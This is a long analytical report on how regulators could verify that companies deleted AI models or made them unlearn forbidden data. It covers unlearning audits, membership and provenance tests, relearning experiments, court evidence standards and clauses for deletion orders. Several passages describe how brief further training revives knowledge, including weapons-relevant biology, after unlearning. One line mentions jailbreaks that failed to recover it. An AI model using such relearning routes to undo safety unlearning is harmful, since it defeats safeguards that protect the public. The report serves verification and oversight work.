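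Differential privacy adds random noise during training. Suppose an investigator knows the whole dataset and wants to detect whether the model trained on one particular email. If her false-positive rate is α, her detection rate can't exceed e^ε × α + δ, where the developer chooses ε and δ, and δ is usually tiny. With an ε of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, she would detect the email at most about 1.1% of the time. For a group of k emails, kε replaces ε, so at 47 emails the limit on her detection rate reaches 100%. Deletion orders concern whole collections of data, so this guarantee would rarely help.

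A structural guarantee also depends on the developer telling the truth about how it built the model. Cryptography can help with this. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), a trainer publishes a commitment to its data and model, which fixes both without revealing them. When a data owner wants records removed, the trainer retrains without them and publishes a commitment to the new model. Calder made no such commitment before it trained the original model, so an investigator would have to rely on its training log and the tests for forbidden data.

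Even a perfect proof that someone ran an unlearning procedure does not show that it worked. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove that someone ran an agreed procedure on an agreed model, but notes that forgetting itself "is not a cryptographic guarantee". The procedure only approximates retraining, so someone still has to measure how well it worked.

### Auditing an unlearned model

In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can pass one test and fail another, and that a company could show regulators only the favorable results. The audit that Gulati and Wunder published in November 2026 makes such selective reporting harder by setting the thresholds in advance and requiring one model to pass every test.

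They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on sets of 1,000 records, either abstracts of research papers or passages from books. They then treated 200 of the records as the ones to delete. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting model on only the other 800, which is exact retraining of the fine-tuning stage. They ran the whole experiment three times with different random choices.

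The membership score divides the model's loss on a record by the starting model's loss on the same record. The auditor calculates the score's AUC for separating the deleted records from records the model never trained on, which should be close to 0.5 (no better than guessing). Before using the score on an unlearned model, she tries it on the exactly retrained one, where she knows the answer. If the average AUC over the three runs is outside 0.45 to 0.55, she rejects the comparison.

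| Records | Model | Result for the exactly retrained model | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | Llama | 0.474 | Yes |
| Paper abstracts | Qwen | 0.473 | Yes |
| Book passages | Llama | 0.122 | No |
| Book passages | Qwen | 0.257 | No |

An auditor who skipped this step would have concluded that exact retraining had failed to delete the book passages. The comparison was probably at fault. The deleted passages came from a pool that the base model had probably seen in its original training, while the comparison passages came from a different pool. Fine-tuning on 800 passages from the first pool seems to have made the model better at predicting the rest of that pool, including the 200 left out of fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen passages from the same pool for the Qwen comparison, the result rose to 0.523. Testing the base model would not have revealed the problem,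 because its result was about 0.46 for both types of record. Gulati and Wunder changed the comparison after seeing the failure and tried the change on only one model, so their diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

The auditor also needs to know how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Gulati and Wunder measured the change in loss on the 200 records on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the change that exact retraining produces. Fine-tuning again on all 1,000 records with different random choices gave 0.001 for the abstracts and −0.008 for the books. A routine update with 200 new records gave 0.132 for the abstracts and 0.063 for the books. A company could therefore produce up to about 13% of the expected change just by maintaining its model.

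**Testing the unlearned model.** The model has to meet three main conditions, and its training must also not have broken down numerically:

- Membership removal: the result for the deleted records must be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Targeted shift: the loss on the deleted records must move at least half as far as exact retraining moves it, while the loss on the retained records moves by no more than a fifth of that distance.
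- Usefulness: perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, must not rise by more than 10% on either the retained records or other text.

Suppose Calder's original has an average loss of 2.00 on the forbidden emails, and an exactly retrained model has a loss of 2.40. The unlearned model would need a loss of at least 2.20 on those emails. Its loss on the lawful documents could rise or fall by at most 0.08, and its loss on other text could rise by at most 0.095, since e^0.095 is about 1.10.

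Exact retraining passed on the paper abstracts in all three runs with Llama. Gulati and Wunder then tried three unlearning methods on the same records, and none passed at any setting they tested. One trains the model to do worse on the deleted records while still training it normally on the rest. Another does something similar but caps the penalty so that the damage can't grow indefinitely. The third trains a student model to agree with the old model on the retained records and disagree with it on the deleted ones.

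Weak settings changed the model too little, and strong ones damaged it. For the first method, four of the seven strengths tested met the membership condition on average, but perplexity on retained records rose at least 12-fold and as much as 49 million-fold. On the repaired book comparison, one aggressive setting scored 0.501, closer to the ideal 0.5 than the exactly retrained model's 0.523, although the model had collapsed in two of the three runs. A model that can no longer predict any text may treat deleted and unseen records alike, so its membership score alone can wrongly suggest that the deletion worked perfectly.

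An auditor has to test the model that the company will use, because an average over several runs can mislead. With one setting, the average over three runs met the conditions for shift and usefulness, but only one of the three models met both, and none met the membership condition.

The study covers two small models altered with adapters, and the researchers describe the thresholds as engineering tolerances. These may also be too lenient for a deletion order. A model could pass even if the deleted records still had up to half their original effect on its loss, provided the membership score couldn't detect it.

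The audit also needs an exactly retrained model. If Calder could afford to make one at full size, it could release that model instead of an unlearned one. Gulati and Wunder suggest using a limited number of retraining runs to check the measure, rather than retraining for every deletion request. Calder's investigator could do this by training a small model once with a sample of the emails and once without. She would then have to assume that the measure works the same way on Calder's much larger model, which the study does not establish.

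The sealed copy of the original would also let her check whether Calder had targeted the right emails. In the experiments, the change in loss after exact retraining separated the deleted records from the retained ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. But only about one in 100 of Calder's documents was a forbidden email. At that rate, Gulati and Wunder project that only 37% to 79% of the flags from their two best detectors would be correct, so she could use the result to check a list Calder had given her but not to compile one.

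### Why equal ability doesn't show that deletion failed

Lawful data can teach a replacement model the same skill, so an unchanged ability, such as the one reflected in Paravision's high rankings a year after its order, does not prove that the old model survived.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports an experiment on a classifier that sorts small photos into ten categories. After the researchers removed a random 30% of the training photos and retrained from scratch, the new classifier still labelled 91.9% of the removed photos correctly, because the remaining photos had taught it the same categories. Its accuracy on test photos was almost the same, at 92.1%. When they removed half of the training photos, the figures were 90.2% on the removed photos and 90.3% on test photos.

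A better sign of deletion is that the model no longer does better on the removed records than on data it never saw. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), the original classifier correctly labelled 100% of the records to be removed and 75.5% of the test data. After exact retraining, the figures were 75.2% and 75.3%. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed the successful deletion, because it hardly changed.

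A retrained model should lose an ability only if the removed data was its main source. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of a model with 1.8 billion weights. The model then did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. But stray fragments can be enough to teach a skill. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps of the language in English documents. Calder's lawful data contains emails from consenting users, so an honestly retrained replacement should draft replies as well as the original.

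### Why a lost ability doesn't show that deletion worked

Unlearning can make knowledge harder to reach without removing it from the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this with facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They used three methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Learning the year of one event shouldn't help with another, so if the model could then answer the test questions, the answers must still have been in its weights.

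For facts that the model had learned in its main training, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, whichever unlearning method they used. For invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, two of the methods left less than 35% of the accuracy recoverable, but the third still left most of it. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, experiments on fine-tuned facts make unlearning look more effective than it would be on Calder's original, which learned the emails in its main training. The methods in Gulati and Wunder's audit failed even in the easier, fine-tuned setting.

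In another experiment, Deeb and Roger hid a set of birthdays in a model's weights to see whether further training would uncover them. The table compares the result with those from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) and *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026).

| Study | What the model had to forget | Accuracy before unlearning | After unlearning | After brief further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
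| *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* | A test set, with the model Yi-6B | 78.9% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| Deeb and Roger | Invented birthdays | 98% | 35% | 83% |
| *Where, What, and How to Forget* | Biology questions relevant to weapons, with Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 38.9% | 61.0% |

The Qwen model needed only 25 steps of training to regain the knowledge. With a newer unlearning method, the knowledge returned more slowly, but accuracy still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

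An investigator who could only query the Yi model would have found nothing wrong. Prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), examples in the prompt and rounding the weights to 4 bits all failed to bring back the knowledge, and only further training restored it. She would need a copy of the weights to train, or a custodian who could do the training for her.

Researchers disagree about which further training brings unlearned knowledge back. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few examples on the forgotten subject restored everything, while unrelated ones did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which even unrelated text restored knowledge. It argues that the form of the text matters more than its topic, because new sentences in the same format as the forgotten ones revived them, while text about the same people in another format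 did not. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose forgotten knowledge did not return after harmless further training. An investigator should therefore try several kinds of text before concluding that the knowledge is gone. Calder could also revive the knowledge by accident in a routine update.

If a model resists further training, a verifier should also check that it still works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same brief training to several unlearned versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Two versions that had changed mostly on the forgotten subject regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. The versions that regained little had often lost their general abilities too, which left them little ability to relearn anything.

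By the time of the test, Calder or the FTC may have destroyed the forbidden data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) describes a method for testing classifiers that needs only the unlearned model and the name of the category it was supposed to forget. The method feeds random numbers into the classifier's last layer in place of the signals from a real picture. It keeps the classifier's labels for the inputs it is most certain about, relabels the least certain ones as the forgotten category, and retrains only that layer. If the classifier can then recognise real pictures from the forgotten category, its earlier layers must still distinguish those pictures from others. Several widely used unlearning methods left categories recoverable in this way. The investigator would still need some real pictures for the final check, but they needn't be the ones the company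 trained on.

### Comparing with an exactly retrained model

Dehghani and colleagues warn that a test which further trains a model on labelled examples of the forgotten category may teach it the ability again, even if little of it had survived unlearning. Their own test avoids such examples, yet only some unlearning methods left a category easier to recover than it was in a classifier retrained without it. The return of an ability therefore doesn't prove that the model had kept it. It is more informative to compare the model with an exactly retrained one that gets the same further training and takes the same test.

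In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) did this with facts about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which is high if a model can complete a memorised answer from its first few words. They gave each model the same brief training on a mixture of deleted and retained text. The table shows the results for RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal signals on the forgotten subject.

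| Model | Extraction strength before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly retrained, 1 billion weights | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| Unlearned, 1 billion weights | 0.105 | 0.742 |
| Exactly retrained, 3 billion weights | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Unlearned, 3 billion weights | 0.054 | 0.755 |

Before the further training, the larger unlearned model leaked less than a model that had never been trained on the deleted text. Afterwards it leaked about nine times as much. An investigator who tested both models only before the further training would have preferred the unlearned one.

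Some methods come closer to matching a retrained model. Chen and colleagues also tried removing the weights that mattered most for the deleted text. In the larger model, this held extraction strength to 0.147 after further training, but the model scored 0.50 for general usefulness, compared with 0.66 for the exactly retrained model. The best method in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) stayed close to the retrained model throughout further training.

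Models that never saw the data resist relearning it much better than unlearned models do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their knowledge of the subject stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Their unrelated abilities did not suffer, although the stricter filter had removed more than 8% of the documents. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not weaken this resistance, but it quickly undid a method that suppresses the knowledge after training. A retrained replacement should therefore behave like these filtered models, and one that relearns the forbidden material unusually fast deserves a closer look.

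*UNO* (2025) gave unlearned image generators 50 further training updates and compared them with a retrained control. The generators trained to forget a type of handwritten digit produced fewer of the forgotten pictures than the control, while all those trained on photos of celebrities' faces produced more. A company's success with one kind of data is therefore weak evidence that the same method worked on another.

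For Calder, the investigator could avoid a full retraining by testing facts instead of skills. The emails contain many details that are hard to guess, such as the date of a particular delivery. She would use the sealed copy to find 500 such facts that the original model knew, and write a question with four possible answers for each. The custodian would then train a temporary copy of the unlearned model on 400 of the facts and test it on the other 100. A model with no knowledge of the emails should get about 25 right, and would get 36 or more only about once in a hundred tries. Deeb and Roger checked their own questions by running this kind of test on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. The investigator should do the same with another company's model, because some answers might be easier to guess than they look. The custodian should destroy the temporary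 copy afterwards, since it will have learned 400 facts from the forbidden emails.

This test works only if the original model learned enough facts from the emails to test. If it saw each email once, it may have remembered very few. The test also doesn't measure general skills such as drafting replies, because practice on one part of a skill improves the rest. Deeb and Roger note that this would make it hard to test whether a model has unlearned coding.

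To test whether the emails still contribute to a general skill, the investigator would need an exactly retrained model of the same size, trained on the same lawful documents. She would give both models the same further training and compare how well they draft replies before and after. If the unlearned model improved much faster, that would suggest some of what it learned from the emails had survived. If it did worse throughout, damage from unlearning would be the likelier explanation. But training the second model would take Calder the month that unlearning was supposed to save, and would give it a lawful replacement anyway.

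## Using the results as evidence in enforcement

Suppose the investigator finds a forgotten copy of the original model on the engineer's laptop after Calder's deadline. Her tests also suggest that the replacement model was trained on some of the forbidden emails, and that the insurer built its assistant from the original's weights. To use any of this in court, she has to connect it to a specific breach and persuade a judge that her tests are reliable.

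### What an enforcer has to prove

The legal route depends on who issued the order. The FTC issued the orders against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Avast, while federal courts issued those against WW, Edmodo and Ring.

| Route | When it applies | What the enforcer must prove | How sure the court must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Breach of an order the FTC issued | The order covered the model, and the company still had it after the deadline | More likely than not |
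| Civil contempt | Breach of an order a court entered | The same, and that the order's wording was clear and specific | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Perjury | A false sworn statement | The statement was false on a point that mattered, and the person who signed it did not believe it | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The FTC can seek a civil penalty for breach of an order even where it couldn't seek one for the original conduct. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the online federal regulations (eCFR). It rose from $51,744 in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*. Breaching a consent order carries the same risk. *United States v. Reader's Digest Ass'n, Inc* (1980), in the U.S. District Court for the District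 of Delaware, concerned penalties for such a breach under an older version of the statute with a $5,000 maximum.

A company that hid one model for a year could therefore owe up to $19.4 million. If the court treated the hidden model as a single continuing violation, the maximum would reach $100 million after just over five years, and a judge can set a lower penalty. A company with a very valuable model might think the risk worth taking.

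The copy on the laptop would be enough for a civil penalty, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that Calder meant to keep it. Perjury would require more evidence, such as an email showing that the officer who signed the statement knew about the laptop, because she may have believed that every copy was gone. Vague statements make perjury even harder to prove. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads. A company that swears only that it deleted "the data required" gives a prosecutor very little to disprove.

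Calder trained the replacement in April, before the 30 May deadline. If its training data included even a few forbidden emails, the order required Calder to destroy it. Calder gave the insurer its copy before the order existed, so proof that the insurer's assistant descends from the original would show what the insurer kept, but not that Calder disobeyed. The FTC would probably need a separate case against the insurer.

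Calder's student model would be a weak basis for a contempt finding. Courts are reluctant to punish a party when there is fair doubt about whether the order covered its conduct, and the wording of the Everalbum order leaves that doubt about models trained on another model's answers.

### Getting a test admitted

In U.S. federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Under the version in force since 1 December 2023, the side that calls the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

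A judge can admit a test that passes this threshold and still find that it proves too little. The last condition also limits what the expert may claim. If a test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, she may not tell the court that she is 99.9% sure the suspect is guilty. She also shouldn't present the 13 document pairs that were enough in the OLMo experiments as a general rule, since Banaei and colleagues warn against treating their collection sizes as requirements for real audits.

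Judges use factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case, to help decide whether a method is reliable. They ask whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts accept it. The tests for deleted models do well on the first factor because anyone with the same models can rerun them. Several date from 2026, so few outsiders have tried to break them. The table compares the tests on the factors where they differ most, the access each needs, and what its results mean.

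| Test | Known error rate | Controlling standard | Access needed | A positive result means | A negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Accidental matches are practically impossible | Federal standards for hash functions | The file and the hash list | The file is an exact copy | Little, because any edit changes the hash |
| Membership inference on one record | Depends on the comparison records | None | Output probabilities and a comparison model | Weak evidence that the model saw the record or something like it | Almost nothing |
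| Dataset inference | Low with matched comparison records, very high with poor ones | None | The same, plus the forbidden records and similar unused ones | The model learned from the collection | Strong if the company would have used most of the data, weak if only a little |
| Random codes in the data | Calculable, because the codes are random | None | Output probabilities and the codes | The model trained on the data | Little, if the model saw each code once |
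| Comparison of hidden units | Exact for the basic version | None | Both models' weights | The models share an origin | Strong against fine-tuning, none against distillation |
| Training order | Calculable, because the shuffle is random | None | Output probabilities and the order of the data | The suspect descends from that training run | Fairly strong, unless later training damaged the model |
| Comparison of answers | Measured on public models only | None | Queries and the original's recorded answers | A shared origin or similar training data | Moderate |
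| Watermark in a student | Calculable on average over possible keys, but one key can be worse | None | Queries and references made before deletion | The suspect learned from text with that key | Weak |
| Relearning after unlearning | Not established | None | Weights, and ideally an exactly retrained model | Some of the forgotten knowledge may have survived | Weak without a retrained model |

The random codes, the hidden units and the training order are the best evidence in court because an expert can calculate their false-positive rates.

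Membership inference on single records is the worst choice of evidence. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge et al., 2026) concludes that such tests are not enough on their own, because a developer can paraphrase the text before training on it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) adds that a high score may come from a similar text, so it can't prove that a developer used a particular document.

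Ertan and colleagues note that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case about training on books, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. An FTC investigator should aim for the same kind of evidence. A training log that lists the emails, or an engineer who remembers adding them, is easier to explain than a p-value. A test result may be most useful as a reason to demand those records.

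### A trial run for watermark evidence

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, measured three text watermarks against the *Daubert* factors. They generated 30 texts with each watermark and ran the matching detectors, which missed 70%, 83% and 80% of the unaltered texts. Then they had a small language model paraphrase the texts. In 200 of the paraphrasing runs, the detector had caught the original text, but it missed the paraphrase in 199 of them. One detector, an open-source version of SynthID, also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) as watermarked.

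They judged that all three methods pass on testability and peer review but fail on error rates and controlling standards, and that researchers accept the methods but forensic practitioners do not.

The miss rates reflect the shortness of the texts, which were only 50 tokens each, more than any weakness in watermarks. If half the vocabulary is green, chance alone gives 25 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a detector with a threshold of four standard deviations needs at least 40 green tokens out of 50. In a text of 10,000 tokens, 52% would be enough. Tests of a student model pool thousands of tokens. Tamim and Khan also did not test Google's own version of SynthID.

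Their complaint about unstable error rates applies to student models too. An earlier study they cite found that the detection rate for one watermark, under the same attack, was 86% on one language model and 33% on another. An expert who has measured a test's error rate on Qwen students can't assume it will be the same for a student of another design. She should make a few students of the suspect's design and test those.

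Tamim and Khan built a 60-point score for forensic readiness. One watermark scored 40, the minimum for a conditional pass, even though its detector missed 83% of the texts carrying it. They warn that courts admitted bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades without adequate validation, which led to wrongful convictions.

### Disputes over access

An accused company will want to see how the test works, and the investigator will want to inspect the company's model. Courts have often refused such requests. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence.

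Two of these cases show how much disclosure can depend on luck. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court ruled against disclosure because it thought that patents and published articles described the method well enough. It relied on validation studies produced largely by the program's developer, who was also a prosecution witness. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure and noted that the developer had written six of the seven studies. The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a rival program. Experts had examined its code and found an undocumented choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt, but they had the code only because a judge in another case had ordered its release.

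Cen and colleagues call this pattern the "privatization of proof," in which a company can insist that the other side justify its request while withholding the information needed to do so. A Calder user who sued over her emails would have this problem. The FTC is in a better position because it can compel companies to produce information.

Under one proposal, one kind of access could often replace another. A company that won't release its weights might instead offer unlimited queries, computing power and user logs. To test whether one model descends from another, a custodian could run the comparison and report only the p-value, so the weights would never leave the company's control. The proposal also includes a three-part test to help judges settle disputes over access, based on existing ideas of relevance, proportionality and necessity.

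The FTC should expect the same demands for its own tools. If its case depends on a private developer's watermark detector, the defence will ask for the code and perhaps the key, and the developer may refuse. A published method such as *Stemma* avoids the argument about code. But *Stemma* assumes that the provider hasn't seen the questions or adjusted its service to evade them, so the investigator should finish her queries before disclosing them.

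### What a positive result is worth

When few of the suspect models are guilty, the share of flags that are correct depends largely on the false-positive rate. Using the Meta researchers' watermark test in its hardest setting, Chang and colleagues detected 45% of students at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an investigator tests 1,000 models at those rates and 10 are students of the deleted model, she can expect 4.5 correct flags and about one false one (0.1% of 990), so 82% of her flags would be correct. With the same detection rate and a false-positive rate of 1%, she could expect 9.9 false flags, and only 31% of her flags would be correct. In practice the looser threshold also detects more students, 65% in that setting, which raises the share of correct flags to 40%.

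This calculation is easier to reuse in the form of odds. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.45 / 0.001 = 450. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If 10 of 1,000 models are students, the odds that a given model is a student are 1 to 99 before the test and 450 to 99 after a positive result, a probability of 82%. For a negative result the ratio is 0.55 / 0.999, about 0.55, so a negative result roughly halves the odds.

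| Chance that the suspect is a student before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 6% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% | 36% |
| 9 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 83% |

If a suspect model had a 50% chance of having learned from the deleted model before the test, a negative result lowers that chance only to 36%, so it would be wrong to tell a court that the test had cleared the suspect model.

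The chance before the test must come from ordinary evidence. It might be one in 1,000 for a developer with no known link to Calder. If Calder's query logs show that the developer's accounts sent 300,000 questions, the chance is far higher, and the same test result supports a much stronger conclusion. An expert should therefore report the likelihood ratio and let the judge estimate the chance before the test. Judges rarely put a number on "clear and convincing", the standard for contempt, but a flag that is right 82% of the time could fall short of it and still meet the ordinary civil standard.

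*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) applies likelihood ratios to signals that a data owner plants in advance. When 10% of the training data carried the signal, its test detected 73.4% of models at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 73, which the paper compares with a common forensic threshold of 10 for "strong evidence". But if the suspect comes from a pool where one in 100 is guilty, a ratio of 73 raises the chance of guilt to only 43%.

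All these figures assume that the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Chang and colleagues found that their worst key flagged unrelated models about five times as often as it should have. If Calder's key were equally bad, its false-positive rate would be 0.5%, and the share of correct flags would fall from 82% to 48%.

Chen and Du found no false positives among 50 independent models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, an investigator who screened the 1,000 models could catch all 10 students but also wrongly flag about 59 independent models.

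### Correcting for many suspects

An investigator who tests 1,000 innocent models at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5%, she would flag a model only if its p-value were 0.00005 or less.

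With 999 decoy keys, the watermark test can't produce a p-value below 0.001. Reaching 0.00005 would take 19,999 decoys. Generating reference texts for all 20,000 keys would take about 9,000 hours on one processor, or less than three weeks on 20. The model has to write these texts before it is deleted, so somebody must decide on the number of suspects by then. The stricter threshold would also catch fewer than 45% of student models.

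The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction that limits the expected share of flags that are false, instead of the chance of having any. The investigator sorts the 1,000 p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.00005, the next with 0.0001, and so on. She finds the last one at or below its limit and flags everyone up to that point. This also fails with 999 decoys, because the lowest possible p-value is 0.001 and the limit reaches that only at the twentieth position. She could flag nobody unless at least 20 suspects had the lowest p-value, and she expects five or six.

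For models built from the original's weights, two rounds of testing work much better. If 10 of 1,000 suspects are descendants, *Stemma* would flag about nine of them and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten unrelated models. The investigator then demands the weights of those 19 and compares their hidden units with those of the sealed copy. Because she has only 19 tests to correct for, a p-value of 0.0026 is enough, and reaching it takes 379 renumbered copies. She can expect to name nearly all nine descendants, with about a 3% chance of including an unrelated model.

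Choosing the 19 by their answers doesn't bias the second round, because renumbering a model's hidden units leaves its answers unchanged. For student models, the second round would have to be a search of their training data instead.

An accused company could also use statistics to defend itself. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* suggests that the company could show its model is no closer to the deleted one than to others on a list of possible parent models.

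### How often to inspect

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat inspection as a game between an auditor and a company that must unlearn some people's data. The company chooses ε, a measure of how much of the data's influence stays in the model, with 0 for complete removal. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, while careless unlearning risks a fine. The auditor chooses m, the number of tests, and treats the company as non-compliant if it fails any of them. The chance of catching it is

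1 − ξᵐe^(−mε)

where ξ is a number close to 1 that depends on the test's false-positive rate. With ε at 0.5 and ξ at 0.99, one test has a 40% chance of catching the company, five have 92%, and ten have 99.4%. The first few tests therefore do most of the work. Larger fines also have less and less effect in the model.

Lin and colleagues conclude that an auditor may do best to inspect less when there are many deletion requests and fines are high, because the company then cuts more corners and is easier to catch. They also conclude that an auditor gains by announcing how intensively she will inspect. But they measure her success partly by fine revenue minus the cost of inspections, and when this matters enough to her, announcing leads to fewer inspections and weaker unlearning. An agency that cares mainly about deletion has less reason to follow this advice. The simulations used a handwritten-digit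 classifier with 7,850 weights, so the percentages won't carry over to a model like Calder's.

The formula also assumes independent tests. Similar membership tests on one model tend to produce the same errors, so it is better to combine different kinds of test, such as a file search, an interview and a comparison of weights. If a company fails on any single bad result, ten independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate would fail an innocent company about 40% of the time.

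A sensible policy for a deletion order would be to announce the test schedule and pass marks but keep the questions secret. Most of the effort should go into the first year, while the company still has its logs and the engineers who know where the files were.

### Presuming that a descendant is tainted

Even with good tests, an enforcer will sometimes have a strong suspicion she can't prove. Mukherjee and Chang propose a presumption of taint for copyright cases that would determine who loses when this happens. The plaintiff would need only basic evidence that the model was principally derived from one whose training a court had found unlawful. The developer would then have to produce evidence of a clean or cured lineage, and courts could also require it to prove that lineage on the ordinary civil standard.

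If the developer failed, the court could order the tainted part disabled, bar use of the model for as long as lawful development would have taken, or order royalties. It would order destruction only in exceptional cases.

Patent law already has a similar rule. If a product probably came from a patented process that outsiders can't observe, the manufacturer may have to prove that it used a different one.

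The developer's main evidence would be a "Provenance Packet" of hashed dataset lists, licences, build scripts and a chart showing which checkpoint came from which. If that didn't settle the dispute, a neutral court-appointed expert would test the model under seal and report only her conclusions. Mukherjee and Chang would let membership tests support other evidence but not decide the case. They also note that courts can penalise a party that fails to keep its logs once it should have foreseen a lawsuit.

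The rule's proponents expect critics to say that it would discourage innovation, and that large firms could afford the record-keeping more easily than small ones. They reply that the presumption starts only after a court has found a violation, that developers can rebut it, and that penalties would be proportionate to the violation. Fine-tuning a lawful model on one's own documents would not trigger the presumption. They think record-keeping will get cheaper as standard tools appear, and that today's legal uncertainty may hurt small firms more than a strict but clear rule would. They compare the likely effect with music after Napster, when licensed streaming replaced illegal file sharing. Another objection, that the rule would undermine fair use in copyright, hardly matters for private data.

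Their reply is convincing for Calder, which knew about the order and controlled the records, but weaker for a developer with no known connection to Calder. If a query-only test with a 1% false-positive rate were enough to trigger the presumption, about seven in ten of the accused developers could be innocent, and a small developer with poor records might be unable to prove its innocence. Before the presumption applies, the enforcer should have to show that the developer had access to the forbidden model, for example through a download record or a match from a test on the weights.

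Most FTC orders would not trigger the presumption, because the companies agreed to them and no court ruled on their conduct. The order itself would have to state that the company accepts the listed models are covered.

### Clauses for future orders

Most obstacles to verification come from the wording of past orders or from evidence that nobody kept, so better clauses in future orders could remove them.

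| Clause | The failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The company lists under oath every covered model, copy and recipient, with file hashes, locations and the method of erasure. | Everalbum's order accepted a single sentence, and its successor's public report gave no number of models. |
| Before anyone erases anything, a custodian copies the models from the live servers and seals them with the training order, a sample of the forbidden records and similar unused ones. | Everalbum had to destroy some photos two months before the models, and most tests need something that deletion removes. |
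| Covered models include any that started from a covered model's weights or trained mainly on its answers. | Everalbum's wording leaves students in doubt. |
| The company sends the order to everyone who received a model, and they reply under oath. | Everalbum, Edmodo and Ring did not have to contact recipients, and Rite Aid's recipients could reply without an oath. |
| An independent assessor checks the deletion and reports to the FTC. | Ring's assessor examines its security programme but not its deletions. |
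| On 14 days' notice, the company lets the assessor run any analysis on the weights of its current models, without copying them. | A provider can change a model that outsiders only query, and under Everalbum's order a company could dispute whether weights are a "record". |
| An outside party receives the replacement's training log piece by piece during training. | Researchers have forged convincing logs after the event. |
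| The replacement gets a new watermark key, and the custodian prepares references for the old key and enough decoys for the expected number of suspects. | A shared key can't distinguish the old model's text from the new one's, and 999 decoys are too few for 1,000 suspects. |
| Both sides agree on the tests, control models, thresholds and corrections before anyone sees a score. | People argued for days over the Pangu model's score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with scores for unrelated models. |
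| If the assessor links a current model to a deleted one and the company can't document its lineage, the order covers it. | Ring's order covers only models the company can reasonably identify, which rewards poor records. |
| The company keeps its deletion records for as long as the order lasts. | Everalbum's successor could discard them after five years of a twenty-year order. |
| A suspended penalty falls due if the sworn statement about deletion was false. | Edmodo's $6 million depends only on the truth of its financial statements. |

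A company negotiating a settlement will resist some of these terms, particularly the assessor's access and the suspended penalty. The FTC should hold out longest for the sworn list and the sealed reference, because nobody can make either after the company has erased the files.
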